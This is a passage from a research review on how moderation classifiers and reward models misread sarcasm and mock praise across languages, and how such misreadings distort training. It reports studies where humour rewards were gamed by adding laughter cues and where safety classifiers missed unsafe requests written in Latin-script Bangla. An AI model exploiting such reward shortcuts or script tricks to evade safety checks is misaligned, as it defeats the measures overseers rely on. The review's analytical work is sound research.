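Metin and Keküllüoğlu excluded entries that were hostile only to a particular person, so a post that merely mocks a leader can appear in *SarcasTraps* only as harmless. As with the complaint about power cuts, a classifier that reads such a post literally still labels it correctly, and it is marked wrong only if it flags the post.

Some of the 48 harmless sarcastic entries that GPT-4.1 labelled correctly may be literal readings of this kind.

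Mock praise of a leader can also express hostility to a group. For example, an entry might thank the president for turning the beaches over to the Syrians. The sarcasm targets the president, but the entry also treats Syrians as a nuisance, so it would probably count as hateful under the annotation rule. A classifier that took the thanks literally would miss the hostility, and the test would record the error. *SarcasTraps* doesn't label such entries separately, so it can't show how often they occur or how well models handle them.

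The false-alarm rates are therefore the most relevant result for harmless mock deference, but they may not hold for ordinary political posts. Metin and Keküllüoğlu chose titles likely to attract hostility, and just over half of the entries are hateful. The set covers one language, one website and three topics. It is unclear how many of the harmless sarcastic entries are about politicians.

Another limitation is that the LLMs tested, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, are well behind the best models of late 2026. A current model might flag far less than 55% of the harmless sarcasm. This limitation applies less to the trained classifiers, because small specialised models are cheap to run and still common in moderation research.

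### Teaching hate speech classifiers about irony

One possible remedy is to train a classifier on irony and hate speech together. *Sarcasm and Implicitness in Abusive Language Detection* (Frenda, 2023) summarises a doctoral thesis that tried this with Italian tweets and news headlines. Italian users sometimes disguise hostility to migrants as praise, such as by calling them "resources".

Frenda's system had one language model make two predictions about each text, whether it was hateful and whether it was ironic. In the simplest version of this method, training minimises the sum of the two errors:

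total error = error on hate + error on irony

Errors in recognising irony and hate both adjust the same underlying model, so it can use features learned from irony to recognise hate. Frenda reports a statistically significant improvement of 33%, with the clearest gains on tweets, where detecting sarcasm helped the system find hateful posts. The summary doesn't give the scores behind the 33%, so the practical size of the gain is hard to judge.

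This approach addresses the main weakness of the trained classifiers in *SarcasTraps*, which was missing sarcastic hate, but it could cause more false alarms. Frenda found that ironic texts in this material tended to be aggressive, especially when they were sarcastic. A model trained on such data could learn to treat sarcasm itself as a sign of hate and wrongly flag jokes about politicians. Training on plenty of harmless political sarcasm should reduce this risk. Frenda also lists friendly or surprised swearing, and the lack of any context beyond the message, as unsolved problems.

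Results in English are mixed. Cabrera, Lei and Ortega (2025), in *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness*, trained a model first on sarcastic Reddit comments, then on implicit hate, and finally on ETHOS, a collection of 998 comments. Starting with sarcasm raised recall on ETHOS by 9.7%. When they tested only implicit hate, in another dataset, precision rose by 8.8% but recall fell by 7.4%, so the model missed more of the indirect hate that the sarcasm training was supposed to help it find.

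Both studies report scores for hateful and harmless posts in general, without separating out the sarcastic ones, so the gains may have come partly from posts that weren't sarcastic. Repeating Frenda's experiment on something like *SarcasTraps* would show whether the classifier caught more sarcastic hate without also flagging more harmless sarcasm.

### Mixed languages and scripts

Non-English political posts often mix languages or use unofficial spelling, which can change a classifier's decision even when the meaning stays the same. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, tested 3,017 posts in three versions: English, Tamil, and a mixture of the two.

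Their classifier, a multilingual model trained on English hate speech, gave each post a risk score from 0 to 1. The system allowed posts below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80, and sent the rest to human review. The researchers chose these thresholds using English posts and kept them for the other versions.

| Outcome | English | Tamil-English | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts sent to review | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |
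| Harmless posts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
| Hateful posts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

Mixing the languages changed the decision for about 27% of posts. One sentence said there was nothing bad about being a Muslim. The system sent the English version to review but flagged the mixed-language version as hateful.

The very low threshold for allowing a post probably explains much of the extra review work. A harmless English post with a score of 0.02 is allowed without review, but if unfamiliar wording raises the score to 0.05, a person has to check it. Fewer hateful posts got through for the same reason, but people who mix languages would face more delays.

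The test isolates the form of the language quite well but does not measure how classifiers handle sarcasm. Software generated the mixed versions, and the researchers discarded about a quarter of them after quality checks. The results also depend heavily on the classifier. Another classifier, MetaHateBERT, flagged 2.9% of harmless English posts and 43.6% of their mixed versions.

Writing in a different script can have the opposite effect and hide harmful text. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLMs on the same requests in Bangla script, in a mixture of Bangla with English, Hindi or Urdu, and in Bangla spelled with Latin letters. On average, the LLMs labelled 47.0% of the unsafe requests as safe in Bangla script, 49.1% in the mixture and 63.4% in Latin letters.

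Three specialised safety classifiers also missed many unsafe requests. PolyGuard missed 32.7% in Bangla script and 60.4% in Latin letters, and IndicGuard missed 30.3% and 62.9%. Llama Guard 3's miss rate was slightly lower in Latin letters (51.8%) than in Bangla script (57.3%), where it was the highest of the three.

The researchers' own small classifier missed no more than 1% in any form, but the test may have been easy. Of the 698 safe requests, 576 came from product reviews that the researchers had converted into customer-support questions with templates, so a classifier could do well by recognising the templates. For the same reason, the low rate of false alarms is weak evidence of how these models would treat a sarcastic complaint about the government.

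Kabir and colleagues therefore also isolate the written form, and they use requests to chatbots rather than political posts. Together with the Tamil study, their results suggest that unfamiliar forms of language don't shift classifiers' errors in a consistent direction. The trained classifier flagged more harmless posts in Tamil-English, while the LLMs missed more harmful requests in Latin-script Bangla. This reverses the pattern in *SarcasTraps*, where the trained classifiers missed more and the LLMs flagged more, but the tasks and models differ too much to draw much from the contrast.

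None of these studies varies sarcasm and language form together. Doing so would require four versions of the same comment, with a plain and a sarcastic version both in a single language and in a mixture. The combined effect might differ from the sum of the separate effects. In a mixed version of the candlelight post, for example, "thank you" might be the only English phrase. A model that handles English best could give those words too much weight and overlook the complaint in the rest of the sentence. Majumder and Sen used Hinglish headlines to test sarcasm but not hate speech.

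### Where criticism ends and toxicity begins

Several other recent studies report errors on political criticism or mock praise but don't measure either separately. *MUTEX* (2026) describes a system that marks the toxic words in Urdu posts. One of its difficult examples is "Wow, what intelligence", used to mean that someone is stupid. Every word is harmless or positive, so it is hard to say which ones the system should mark.

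Text that mixed Urdu with English lowered the system's F1 by 1.4 points. In a sample of 500 predictions, the paper attributes 28% of errors to context-dependent toxicity, including sarcasm, but elsewhere it gives 22.5% for sarcasm and implicit toxicity. Neither figure measures how often the system fails on sarcastic posts, because the test data does not label sarcasm.

A newer LLM-based detector produced few false alarms on English Reddit posts about AI. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), it flagged 32 of 654 posts that people considered non-toxic, or 4.9%. Seven of these were jokes, satire, quotations or remarks the writers made about themselves. Another 22 were strongly worded criticism of AI companies and products, or disagreement with the other side. The 4.9% is not comparable to GPT-4.1's 55% in *SarcasTraps* because most of the 654 posts were probably not sarcastic, and the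 study doesn't give the number that were.

Toxicity labels sometimes don't separate criticism from abuse. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) examines systems that rewrite toxic text to make it harmless. The toxic examples in its Hebrew test data mixed explicit insults, partisan hate and ordinary political disapproval. Models often removed non-toxic criticism and sometimes left implicit hostility in place. For a political writer, such a rewrite may be worse than a false alarm, because the post stays up without its criticism.

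Context can help a model find the target of a remark. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) tested four LLMs on 4,500 comments, with and without a short description of the video or post each comment responded to. The description raised recall by 12 percentage points on average. GPT-4.1 missed 962 toxic comments without it and 708 with it. Recall doesn't measure whether the description also led the models to flag more harmless comments, which would matter a great deal for satire.

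One of the comments read, "Why did they elect a sick person?" Without context, none of the models flagged it. When told that it referred to a Serbian politician who had struggled in an interview, they all did, and this counted as a success because the annotators had labelled the comment toxic. *SarcasTraps* would either exclude a jibe at one politician or treat it as harmless, so flagging it could only lower a model's score.

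## Tests of reward models outside English

No published study appears to have tested a reward model on sarcasm or mock politeness, including mock deference, in any language. The closest is ZhenhuanBench, but Kang and colleagues used it to ask language models what a character meant, not to have a reward model choose between replies to that character. A model might recognise a sarcastic remark when asked about it and still give a high score to a reply that takes it as a compliment.

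The evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from tests in English. It covers how reward models handle translated prompts and local customs, whether flattery raises the scores they give, and how well they rate humour.

### Two places where irony can enter

Irony can be in the user's message or in the chatbot's reply. Suppose a user shows a chatbot the candlelight post, written during a winter of power cuts, and asks for help answering the comments under it. One reply suggests thanking everyone who shares the user's gratitude to the leader, and another suggests listing the dates of the power cuts. Both replies are sincere, so which one the reward model should score as more helpful depends on what the user meant by the post.

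Suppose the user asks for a satirical thank-you letter to the energy minister. One reply gushes about romantic evenings in the dark, and another says plainly that the minister has failed. Because the user asked for satire, the reward model has to judge whether the praise works as criticism. If it reads the first letter literally, it might score it low as propaganda, or score it high because it sounds warm. The high score would be the right choice for the wrong reason, and a test with only these two replies couldn't detect that mistake. The test would also need a letter that praises the minister sincerely.

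A reward model that prefers warm wording could favour a friendly reply to the ironic post even if the reply missed the point. With the letter, it would favour satire and sincere praise alike.

### How far accuracy falls from English

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-REWARDBENCH*, made the first broad comparison of reward models across languages. They used Google Translate to translate about 2,870 items from RewardBench, an English benchmark, into 23 languages. Each item has a prompt, a better reply and a worse reply. A model is right if it prefers the better reply, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

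The tests covered LLM judges, scalar reward models (which give each reply a number) and implicit reward models. An implicit reward model is a chatbot trained directly on preferences, whose own probabilities serve as scores. Accuracy was lower than in English by an average of 3% for the judges and more than 8% for each of the other types. The largest drops were 6% for a judge and over 13% for the other types.

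| Model | Type | Average accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 83.5% | 81.9% (Persian) | 85.2% (French) |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 76.2% | 64.0% (Hebrew) | 79.8% (Spanish) |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | Implicit | 68.1% | 57.5% (Persian) | 73.6% (German) |
| Tülu 2.5 13B RM | Scalar | 66.9% | 56.3% (Hindi) | 75.2% (Portuguese) |

Accuracy tended to be higher in languages with more data. Averaged over all the models, it ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese. But the amount of data can't fully explain the differences, because Gureja and colleagues class Hindi and Persian as high-resource languages, and both appear among the lowest scores. The writing system may also matter, since the models did best on Latin and Cyrillic scripts.

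The benchmark also has no low-resource languages among its 23, according to *Lost in Translation* (2026), though one would expect the most trouble with those. That paper's own benchmark, a similar one for models that also process images, adds Bengali and Kazakh.

The drop in accuracy also depended on the task. For the ten best models, it was about six points on ordinary chat and about two on reasoning, where answers are easier to verify. The URM model lost nearly 21 points on chat. The larger drop on chat is discouraging for irony, which is more likely to appear in conversation than in a coding problem. Translation quality may explain some of the drop, since replacing a weaker translation system with Google Translate raised accuracy by 1–3%.

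Newer models do much better on this benchmark. *CroCo* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar reward model, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an LLM judge, both beat the original models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested models on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese items. Qwen3-235B, used as a judge, scored 92.3%, and the scalar Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 90.1%. *mR3* (2025) still describes reward models as worse outside English, but one of its two sources for this is M-RewardBench. The 2024 figures probably exaggerate the current gap, at least in well-resourced languages.

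### Why translated items can't test local irony

A high score on M-RewardBench is weak evidence that a model understands mock deference. The prompts were originally in English, and Gureja and colleagues removed those built around English words, letters or grammar that don't carry over. This makes the comparison between languages fairer, but it also means that no item depends on a Korean verb ending or on who called whom "Great Leader". Even if an English item were ironic, its Korean translation would test whether a model understands English speakers' irony. The Hinglish versions of headlines from *The Onion* have the same weakness.

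The gold labels came from English too. Gureja and colleagues checked samples with native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish, who agreed with the original preference 94–98% of the time after the items were cleaned up. This is good evidence that the translations kept the English preference, but it doesn't show what Indonesian users would have preferred if they had written the prompts. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test cultural preferences.

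One item does involve figurative language. A user asks in Indonesian for the best way to "destroy" an opponent at chess. One reply gives tips on strategy, while the other refuses to advise on harming or destroying anyone, physically or metaphorically. A reward model that preferred the refusal would be treating a harmless figure of speech as hostile. Gureja and colleagues present the item as a disagreement between a reward model and a native speaker, but elsewhere they describe it as one between the speaker and the original English label. Either way, a dead metaphor that works in both languages is much easier to interpret than praise whose meaning depends on local politics.

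### Higher scores for the same text

Accuracy on pairs can also hide large differences in scores between languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four scalar reward models and four LLM judges the same material in 23 languages, including English. The models tended to give higher scores in languages with less data. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web text and its average score was −0.81, where −1 would mean a perfectly reversed order.

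A reward model can score replies in one language too high and still rank them accurately against each other. If it adds eight points to every reply in Ukrainian, the gap between any two Ukrainian replies stays the same, so their ranking doesn't change. The extra points matter when a developer uses a fixed cutoff.

One prompt asked why free speech leads to hate speech. The worse reply accepted the premise, and the better reply challenged it. A Skywork reward model ranked the two correctly in both English and Ukrainian, but it scored the worse reply −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. A single cutoff for all languages therefore rejected the English version and accepted the Ukrainian one. Across all the safety items, this model accepted 23% of English replies and 67% of Ukrainian ones, although its accuracy on pairs was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian.

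Setting a separate cutoff for each language requires software that can identify the language, and such software makes errors on code-switched text. Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English, and a standard tool labelled 44% of these mixed prompts as English. The system then applied the English cutoff, which was lower for this model, and accepted 75% of the replies instead of the intended 50%.

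The cause is uncertain. Models gave higher scores to text they predicted less well, but scores still differed by language after Zhou and colleagues controlled for this. They describe the translations as professional human work, whereas Gureja and colleagues say they used Google Translate. If machine translation is worse in lower-resource languages, the high scores there are even more surprising.

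A test of mock deference would have to allow for this bias. If a reward model scored a satirical letter higher in Hindi than in English, it might just score Hindi text higher in general. It is more useful to compare the satirical letter with a sincere one in the same language.

### Knowledge of local culture

Zhang, Chen and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *The Mask of Civility*, built CARB, a benchmark that depends more on local knowledge. Its 8,576 prompts cover everyday knowledge, values, safety and idioms in ten cultures, each associated with one language: Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese. The model has to pick the best of four replies, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

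Strong LLMs wrote the correct replies using a reference text about the right culture, and LLMs wrote the wrong ones using a reference that didn't match. A wrong reply may therefore be fluent and polite but mistaken about the custom, which makes it harder to spot from style alone.

Qwen3-235B, used as a judge, had the best average, at 76.5%. GPT-4.1 came second with 75.9%. The best scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, was fifth with 73.0%. Models generally scored highest on safety and lowest on values.

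Scores were lower and more variable in lower-resource languages overall, but the top four models all did better in Thai than in English. One of them, Qwen3-235B, scored 79.8% in Thai and 71.5% in English. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a scalar model, followed the overall pattern, scoring 77.5% in English, 68.6% in Thai and 64.3% in Vietnamese. Each culture has its own set of questions, so a difference between two languages may mean only that one set was harder.

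CARB seems to predict chatbots' performance on cultural tasks better than M-RewardBench does. When the researchers trained chatbots with 17 different reward models, the reward models' CARB scores explained over 60% of the variation in the chatbots' results on cultural tests, while their M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%.

This test is still far from covering political irony. Many prompts began as English material that GPT-4o turned into questions and translated. The idioms are non-literal, but they have settled meanings that a model can learn from a dictionary. No dictionary lists "Thank you for another evening by candlelight", and its meaning depends on whether the power is out. A reward model that fails on well-known customs is unlikely to understand a dispute over a village's electricity, but success on customs doesn't show that it could.

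### Reacting to wording instead of meaning

Zhang and colleagues also tested what the reward models were responding to by altering the replies to 100 everyday-knowledge items in each of Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. They made four kinds of changes. The first changed the central cultural fact but kept the name of the culture. The other three removed the name, changed the language of the reply, or rephrased it.

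In a constructed example, a reply says that people in Spain eat twelve grapes at midnight on New Year's Eve. Changing the grapes to olives makes the reply false, so its score should drop sharply. Removing "in Spain" or reordering the sentence should change the score much less.

The researchers compared how much the scores of five scalar reward models changed. For five generative models, they measured the change in the probability the model assigned to the reply. The best scalar model and the two best generative models responded strongly to the false fact and weakly to the other alterations. Changes in wording, labels or language affected the other seven models more than a change in what the reply claimed.

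Some of these reactions may be reasonable. A user who asks a question in Arabic probably wants an answer in Arabic, so a reply in another language deserves a lower score. Removing the name of the country can also make a reply vaguer. The weak reaction to false facts is more worrying because it has no good justification.

In a separate experiment, they translated replies into ten languages and kept the original prompt. They measured consistency as e^(−k|Δ|), where Δ is the change in score and k controls how quickly consistency falls as the change grows. An unchanged score gives 1, and a large change gives a value near 0. Better reward models were more consistent, but the language of the reply affected all of them, and two of the five scalar models favoured English.

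The same design would suit mock deference. A tester could leave the candlelight post unchanged and vary one fact in the prompt, mentioning either a lantern festival or a winter of power cuts. The reward model should prefer a reply that shares the user's delight in the first case and one that acknowledges the complaint in the second. A model that kept the same preference would be responding to the thanks and not the situation. Many models might fail, given that the seven barely responded to a false fact, but this is a guess until someone runs the test.

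### Think-as-Locals

To make models pay more attention to content, Zhang and colleagues used a method called Think-as-Locals, which trains LLMs to write criteria for a culturally appropriate reply before choosing one. It uses reinforcement learning with a two-part reward. The first part is +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. The second part measures how much the written criteria raise the model's probability of making the correct choice, compared with choosing without them.

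The table shows accuracy before and after training for three sizes of Qwen2.5, tested in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese.

| Model size | M-RewardBench before | M-RewardBench after | CARB before | CARB after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 77.1% | 80.4% | 62.6% | 78.8% |
| 14 billion | 80.4% | 84.0% | 63.6% | 82.1% |
| 32 billion | 86.0% | 89.5% | 71.4% | 84.3% |

The gains on CARB are large, and the smallest trained model outscored Qwen3-235B, but much of the improvement probably came from the training data. RM-R1, an earlier method that also has the model reason before judging, scored 54.6% in its published form. Retraining it on the Think-as-Locals data raised its score to 75.5%, only about three points below Think-as-Locals at the same size.

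When the alterations to the replies were repeated, the trained model reacted more to changed facts and less to changed wording. Although written criteria can't supply a missing fact, they might also expose misreadings of irony, for instance if a model wrote that a good reply to the candlelight post should "share the user's gratitude to the leader".

### Do reward models favour flattery?

A common worry is that reward models give high scores to polite or flattering text. If so, they might be especially likely to score insincere praise too highly. The evidence is mixed, and all of it concerns English.

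Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested the effect of flattery using pairs of replies that differed mainly in how flattering they were. They generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o then rewrote a reply to agree with the user more effusively, and rewrote that version to remove the flattery. Because both versions had been rewritten, the comparison was less likely to pick up side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair.

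People chose the flattering version about half the time. Four scalar reward models chose it about as often or slightly less often, so they showed no general bias towards flattery. Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) did show this bias, choosing the flattering version about 75–85% of the time.

Although the overall rates were similar, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs. That is only a little better than the 50% expected if people and a model each chose the flattering reply half the time at random. Training the reward models on examples that penalised flattery raised disagreement to 44.4%.

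Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, looked for a politeness bias in human choices. They used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of about 169,000 pairs of conversations in which people had marked the better reply. Whether a reply was chosen correlated at about 0.017 with positive sentiment and −0.007 with politeness markers, both practically zero.

This doesn't contradict the flattery experiment, because the two studies measure different things. Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the flattery in a reply and observed the effect on a model's choice, so they can draw some conclusions about cause, at least for flattery written by GPT-4o. Oprea and Bâra report correlations in existing human labels. These show that people in this dataset had no simple overall preference for polite replies, but they don't show how a reward model trained on those labels would score a politer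 version of the same reply.

An overall correlation can also hide opposite preferences that cancel out. If people prefer the politer reply in 60 of 100 everyday chats, but the blunter one in 60 of 100 chats where the user asks for something dangerous, the overall correlation between politeness and preference is zero, even though politeness mattered in both kinds of chat.

The politeness counts may also have hidden much of any difference between the chosen and rejected replies, because they may have included the conversation that both replies share. Each entry in HH-RLHF contains a whole conversation, and the two entries in a pair usually differ only in the last reply. The chosen texts averaged 956 characters, only 16 more than the rejected ones, and texts of this length look more like conversations than single replies.

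In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on two other sets of human preferences and related the models' performance to 84 features of the replies, including politeness and sycophancy. The sycophancy features contributed little overall, while the models relied too heavily on length and on whether a reply complied with the request. On unseen pairs, the models did worse when the reply that people preferred was the only one to accept the user's framing without question. A strong bias towards agreement would produce the opposite result, although these associations don't prove cause.

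The claim that reward models generally favour flattery is therefore weak, at least for the models tested. It also has limited relevance to mock deference, because these studies concern flattery of the user. A chatbot flatters the user whether it answers the candlelight post with "How right you are to be grateful!" or "You're absolutely right to be angry about the power cuts!", so a bias towards flattery wouldn't favour either reply. Whether reward models score praise of politicians highly is a separate question.

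In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave ten reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked about 2,000 words associated with moral values by their scores. Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked authority words higher, and loyalty words lower, than those built on Google's Gemma. The language model a reward model is built on can therefore affect how it scores words that express deference.

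The same differences appeared when the prompts asked for the worst thing ever. Llama-based models also ranked authority words higher as answers to that question, whereas a simple preference for authority would be expected to make them rank those words lower. This suggests that the words themselves receive higher scores, whatever the speaker thinks of authority, which could be a problem when expressions of loyalty are insincere. But the replies were single English words, and a full sentence may give a reward model enough information to overcome the effect.

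### When the reply itself is a joke

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) provides the nearest multilingual evidence on how well reward models judge the quality of satire. It tests preferences between pieces of creative writing, using 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs. Trained annotators scored the texts for creativity, and the researchers kept pairs that were similar in length, grammar and factual accuracy. This removed many of the clues that reward models normally rely on.

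The four scalar reward models averaged 52.7%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. On Chinese humour, they scored between 40.4% and 54.1%. The percentages suggest about 109 humorous Chinese pairs, which would give each score a margin of error of around nine points, so none of these models was demonstrably better than guessing. Three reward models that reason before choosing scored 45.0%, 66.7% and 67.9%. The English results are harder to trust because two different scalar models have almost identical rows of scores, probably through a copying error.

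Reasoning helped here, but it doesn't help on every test. Of these models, an RM-R1 model built on Qwen2.5-7B did best on both Chinese humour and creative writing overall. What appears to be the same model scored 54.6% on CARB, below the 62.6% of the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. It may be good at recognising lively writing but know little about the cultures described, and judging political satire requires both that skill and cultural knowledge.

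The humour pairs also don't separate sarcasm from other jokes, and nothing indicates that any of them mock a politician. A reward model could score well on these pairs by preferring original wording and still fail to identify whom a satirical letter mocks.

A reward designed for humour can be easy to fool. Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, had a language model act as the audience in an English conversation and rewarded a chatbot for how likely that audience was to laugh. Adding "Haha!" to the chatbot's message increased the probability of laughter about 580-fold on average (6.36 on a natural-log scale). Laughter from the other speaker also raised the chatbot's score on its next turn, even though the chatbot had done nothing to earn the increase.

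Larson removed the laughter from the text given to the audience model, which blocked most of these shortcuts, but three emoji and "xD" still worked. A different reward was meant to recognise replies that were surprising yet understandable. It accepted 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies whose words had been shuffled into nonsense. Adding a fluency check blocked the nonsense but also rejected some of the witty replies, and Larson abandoned this reward.

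These rewards were experimental, so their failures don't show how an ordinary reward model would treat a joke. They do suggest a risk for deadpan satire such as Soviet stiob. A reward that depends on laughter cues would give such texts low scores, and training on it would encourage the chatbot to signal when it is joking, which would remove the jokes' deniability.

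## What misread labels do to a model trained on them

If most annotators read the candlelight post as sincere thanks, a reward model trained on their choices will learn to treat it that way, and a chatbot trained with that reward model may too. No study has traced this whole sequence for mock deference, but several have measured parts of it or close equivalents.

### Four routes into training

Annotators can misread a post when they choose between replies to it, and so can a machine judge that replaces them. A toxicity filter can remove sarcastic text before training begins, and a chatbot that learns from its users can count sarcastic thanks as approval.

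| Route | Evidence of misreading | Evidence of the effect on a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference labels | Measured for irony labels, inferred for choices between replies | Inferred |
| Machine judges | Measured for sarcasm and mock politeness | Inferred |
| Toxicity filters | Measured for classifiers on Turkish sarcasm, inferred for filters on training text | Inferred |
| Sarcastic thanks | Measured in one study | Measured only for polite thanks after a failure |

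Reward models' scores on CARB predicted how well the chatbots trained with them did on cultural tasks, which is some general evidence that a reward model's weaknesses carry over to the chatbot.

### When flipped labels reverse a preference

Return to the two replies that explain the candlelight post. The one about power cuts is better than the one about gratitude, and annotators who understood the post would choose it with probability *p*. Misreading flips a label with probability *e*. The better reply then wins either because the annotator would have chosen it and the label didn't flip, or because they would have chosen the other reply and the label did flip:

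observed rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

With *p* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.1, the observed rate is 0.74. The reward model still scores the better reply higher, but the best-fitting gap between the two rewards shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05. With *e* = 0.7, the observed rate is 0.38 and the gap is −0.49, so the reward model learns to prefer the worse reply. The observed rate minus one half equals (*p* − ½)(1 − 2*e*), which changes sign when *e* passes 0.5.

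These rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured *e* for mock deference. Ordinary carelessness could not plausibly produce a rate of 0.7, since even an annotator choosing at random would get only about half of the labels wrong. That rate is more plausible if 70% of the annotators have never heard of the power cuts and choose the reply that fits the literal meaning.

If such pairs make up 2% of the data, the flips affect 0.02 × 0.7 = 1.4% of all labels. The same number of flips spread evenly over the dataset would lower the observed rate only from 0.80 to 0.79, but because these are concentrated in one kind of text, they reverse the preference for that text.

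The fault barely changes a reward model's average accuracy. On a test set labelled by people who understood the posts, a model with the reversed preference would agree with 20% of the labels on these pairs instead of 80%, which would lower its overall accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. If the original annotators also labelled the test set, the reversed model would agree with 62% of their labels on these pairs, compared with 38% for a correct model, so the misreading would raise measured overall accuracy by about half a percentage point.

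The calculation assumes that the reward model can distinguish these pairs from others. If it can't, pairs from similar-looking posts with sincere thanks will also influence it. Those pairs favour the grateful interpretation too, so they would probably make the error worse.

### Why more labels cure only random noise

If annotators flip 40% of labels at random and the better reply still wins 56% of the time, the majority of 25 independent labels would favour the worse reply about 27% of the time. With 1,000 labels, this would almost never happen.

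When 70% of annotators misread a post, collecting more labels makes the worse reply more likely to win, just as enlarging a panel of irony annotators can make a wrong majority more likely. With 25 labels, the better reply has about an 11% chance of winning by luck. With 1,000, it has almost none, so more data from the same annotators only makes the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking.

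*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) makes the related point that many different reward functions can explain the same preferences, and that a larger sample does not settle which is right. For example, a reward model might prefer replies that fit what the user means, or replies that fit the tone of the user's words. Both rules rank replies the same way when tone and meaning agree, as they do in most conversations. The rules differ on ironic messages, and if annotators misread those, the data will favour the rule about tone.

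*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a few concentrated errors had a large effect. Peng and colleagues trained reward models on users' reactions to a chatbot's replies, using an LLM to sort the reactions by satisfaction. Some users had complained after the chatbot correctly refused a dangerous request, and these complaints counted against the refusals. The researchers corrected about 572 such labels in a dataset of 186,000, or 0.3%. The table shows the accuracy of their smaller reward model with and without these corrections.

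| Test | With the correction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Mathematics | 75.6% | 74.6% |
| Code | 65.8% | 64.8% |
| Preferring to refuse a dangerous request | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Preferring to help with a harmless request | 72.0% | 97.0% |

The preference reversed on dangerous requests, much as in the calculation above. Tests of only chat, mathematics and code would have missed this, because scores there changed by a point or less.

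The correction also made the model much more likely to favour refusing a harmless request, so part of the change was a general shift towards refusals. The exact size of the effect is uncertain. When the researchers left out both the correction and another cleaning step, accuracy on dangerous requests was 39.7%, higher than when they left out the correction alone. These errors involved refusals rather than irony, but in both cases a small, recognisable group of examples had labels that were mostly wrong in one direction.

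### Sarcastic thanks as positive feedback

Explicit approval is rare in chatbot conversations, so a few misread reactions can matter. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, Peng and colleagues found that about 82% gave no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. If 20 sarcastic thank-yous were added to the roughly 100 positive messages in such a sample, they would make up a sixth of the positive feedback.

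Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, measured how often a model mistakes sarcasm for approval. Qwen3-32B wrote reactions to an assistant's work, including sarcastic remarks and polite complaints, and later labelled them as approval, disapproval or unclear. It labelled about half of the sarcastic reactions as approval, even though it had written them to be sarcastic and could see the reply they referred to. It also labelled about half of the polite complaints as approval.

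Kongsilp used Qwen3-32B's labels to train a small feedback model. A shopping assistant model with 0.6 billion parameters then attempted 30 purchases a day in a simulated shop, and each night it trained on the attempts that the feedback model had classified as successful.

In one experiment, two of five assistants scored 55 and 57 out of 100 after two weeks, close to the 62 scored by assistants trained on the true outcomes. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. Each of these three had learned from one to three failed attempts that ended with a simulated user politely giving up. In one case, the assistant bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The feedback model gave this reaction its top score.

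The three assistants had learned not to buy anything. Almost everything they learned from afterwards was also a failure, presumably because people keep politely thanking an assistant for trying even when it buys nothing.

This is direct evidence that taking polite words literally can ruin a model, but the thanks in these cases were sincere and meant for the effort. Sarcastic thanks would probably do similar damage if the feedback model also took them literally. Three bad examples can dominate one night's training of a very small model, but they would hardly affect a large chatbot trained on millions of reactions unless the same mistake recurred throughout the data.

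Kongsilp then built a feedback model that first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. It also accepted 59% of plain statements of approval, down from 70%. Four of the five assistants trained with it did well for two weeks, but their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60. The examples they learned from were still mostly correct, but there were few of them.

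*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a related problem with thumbs-up buttons in commercial chatbots. Users tend to press the button at the end of a conversation, when they are saying thank you and good night. Models trained to predict the thumbs-up relied too heavily on the mood of earlier messages and too little on the quality of the latest reply. The developers used these predictions only as an additional score for ranking replies, not directly as a reward.

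*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses heart reactions as a reward, partly because their sentiment is supposed to be unambiguous. That seems reasonable for most hearts, but a user may add one sarcastically to a cheerful but useless answer about power cuts. The sarcasm is then even harder to detect than in a written thank-you, because there is less text to reveal it.

### Translating replies before scoring them

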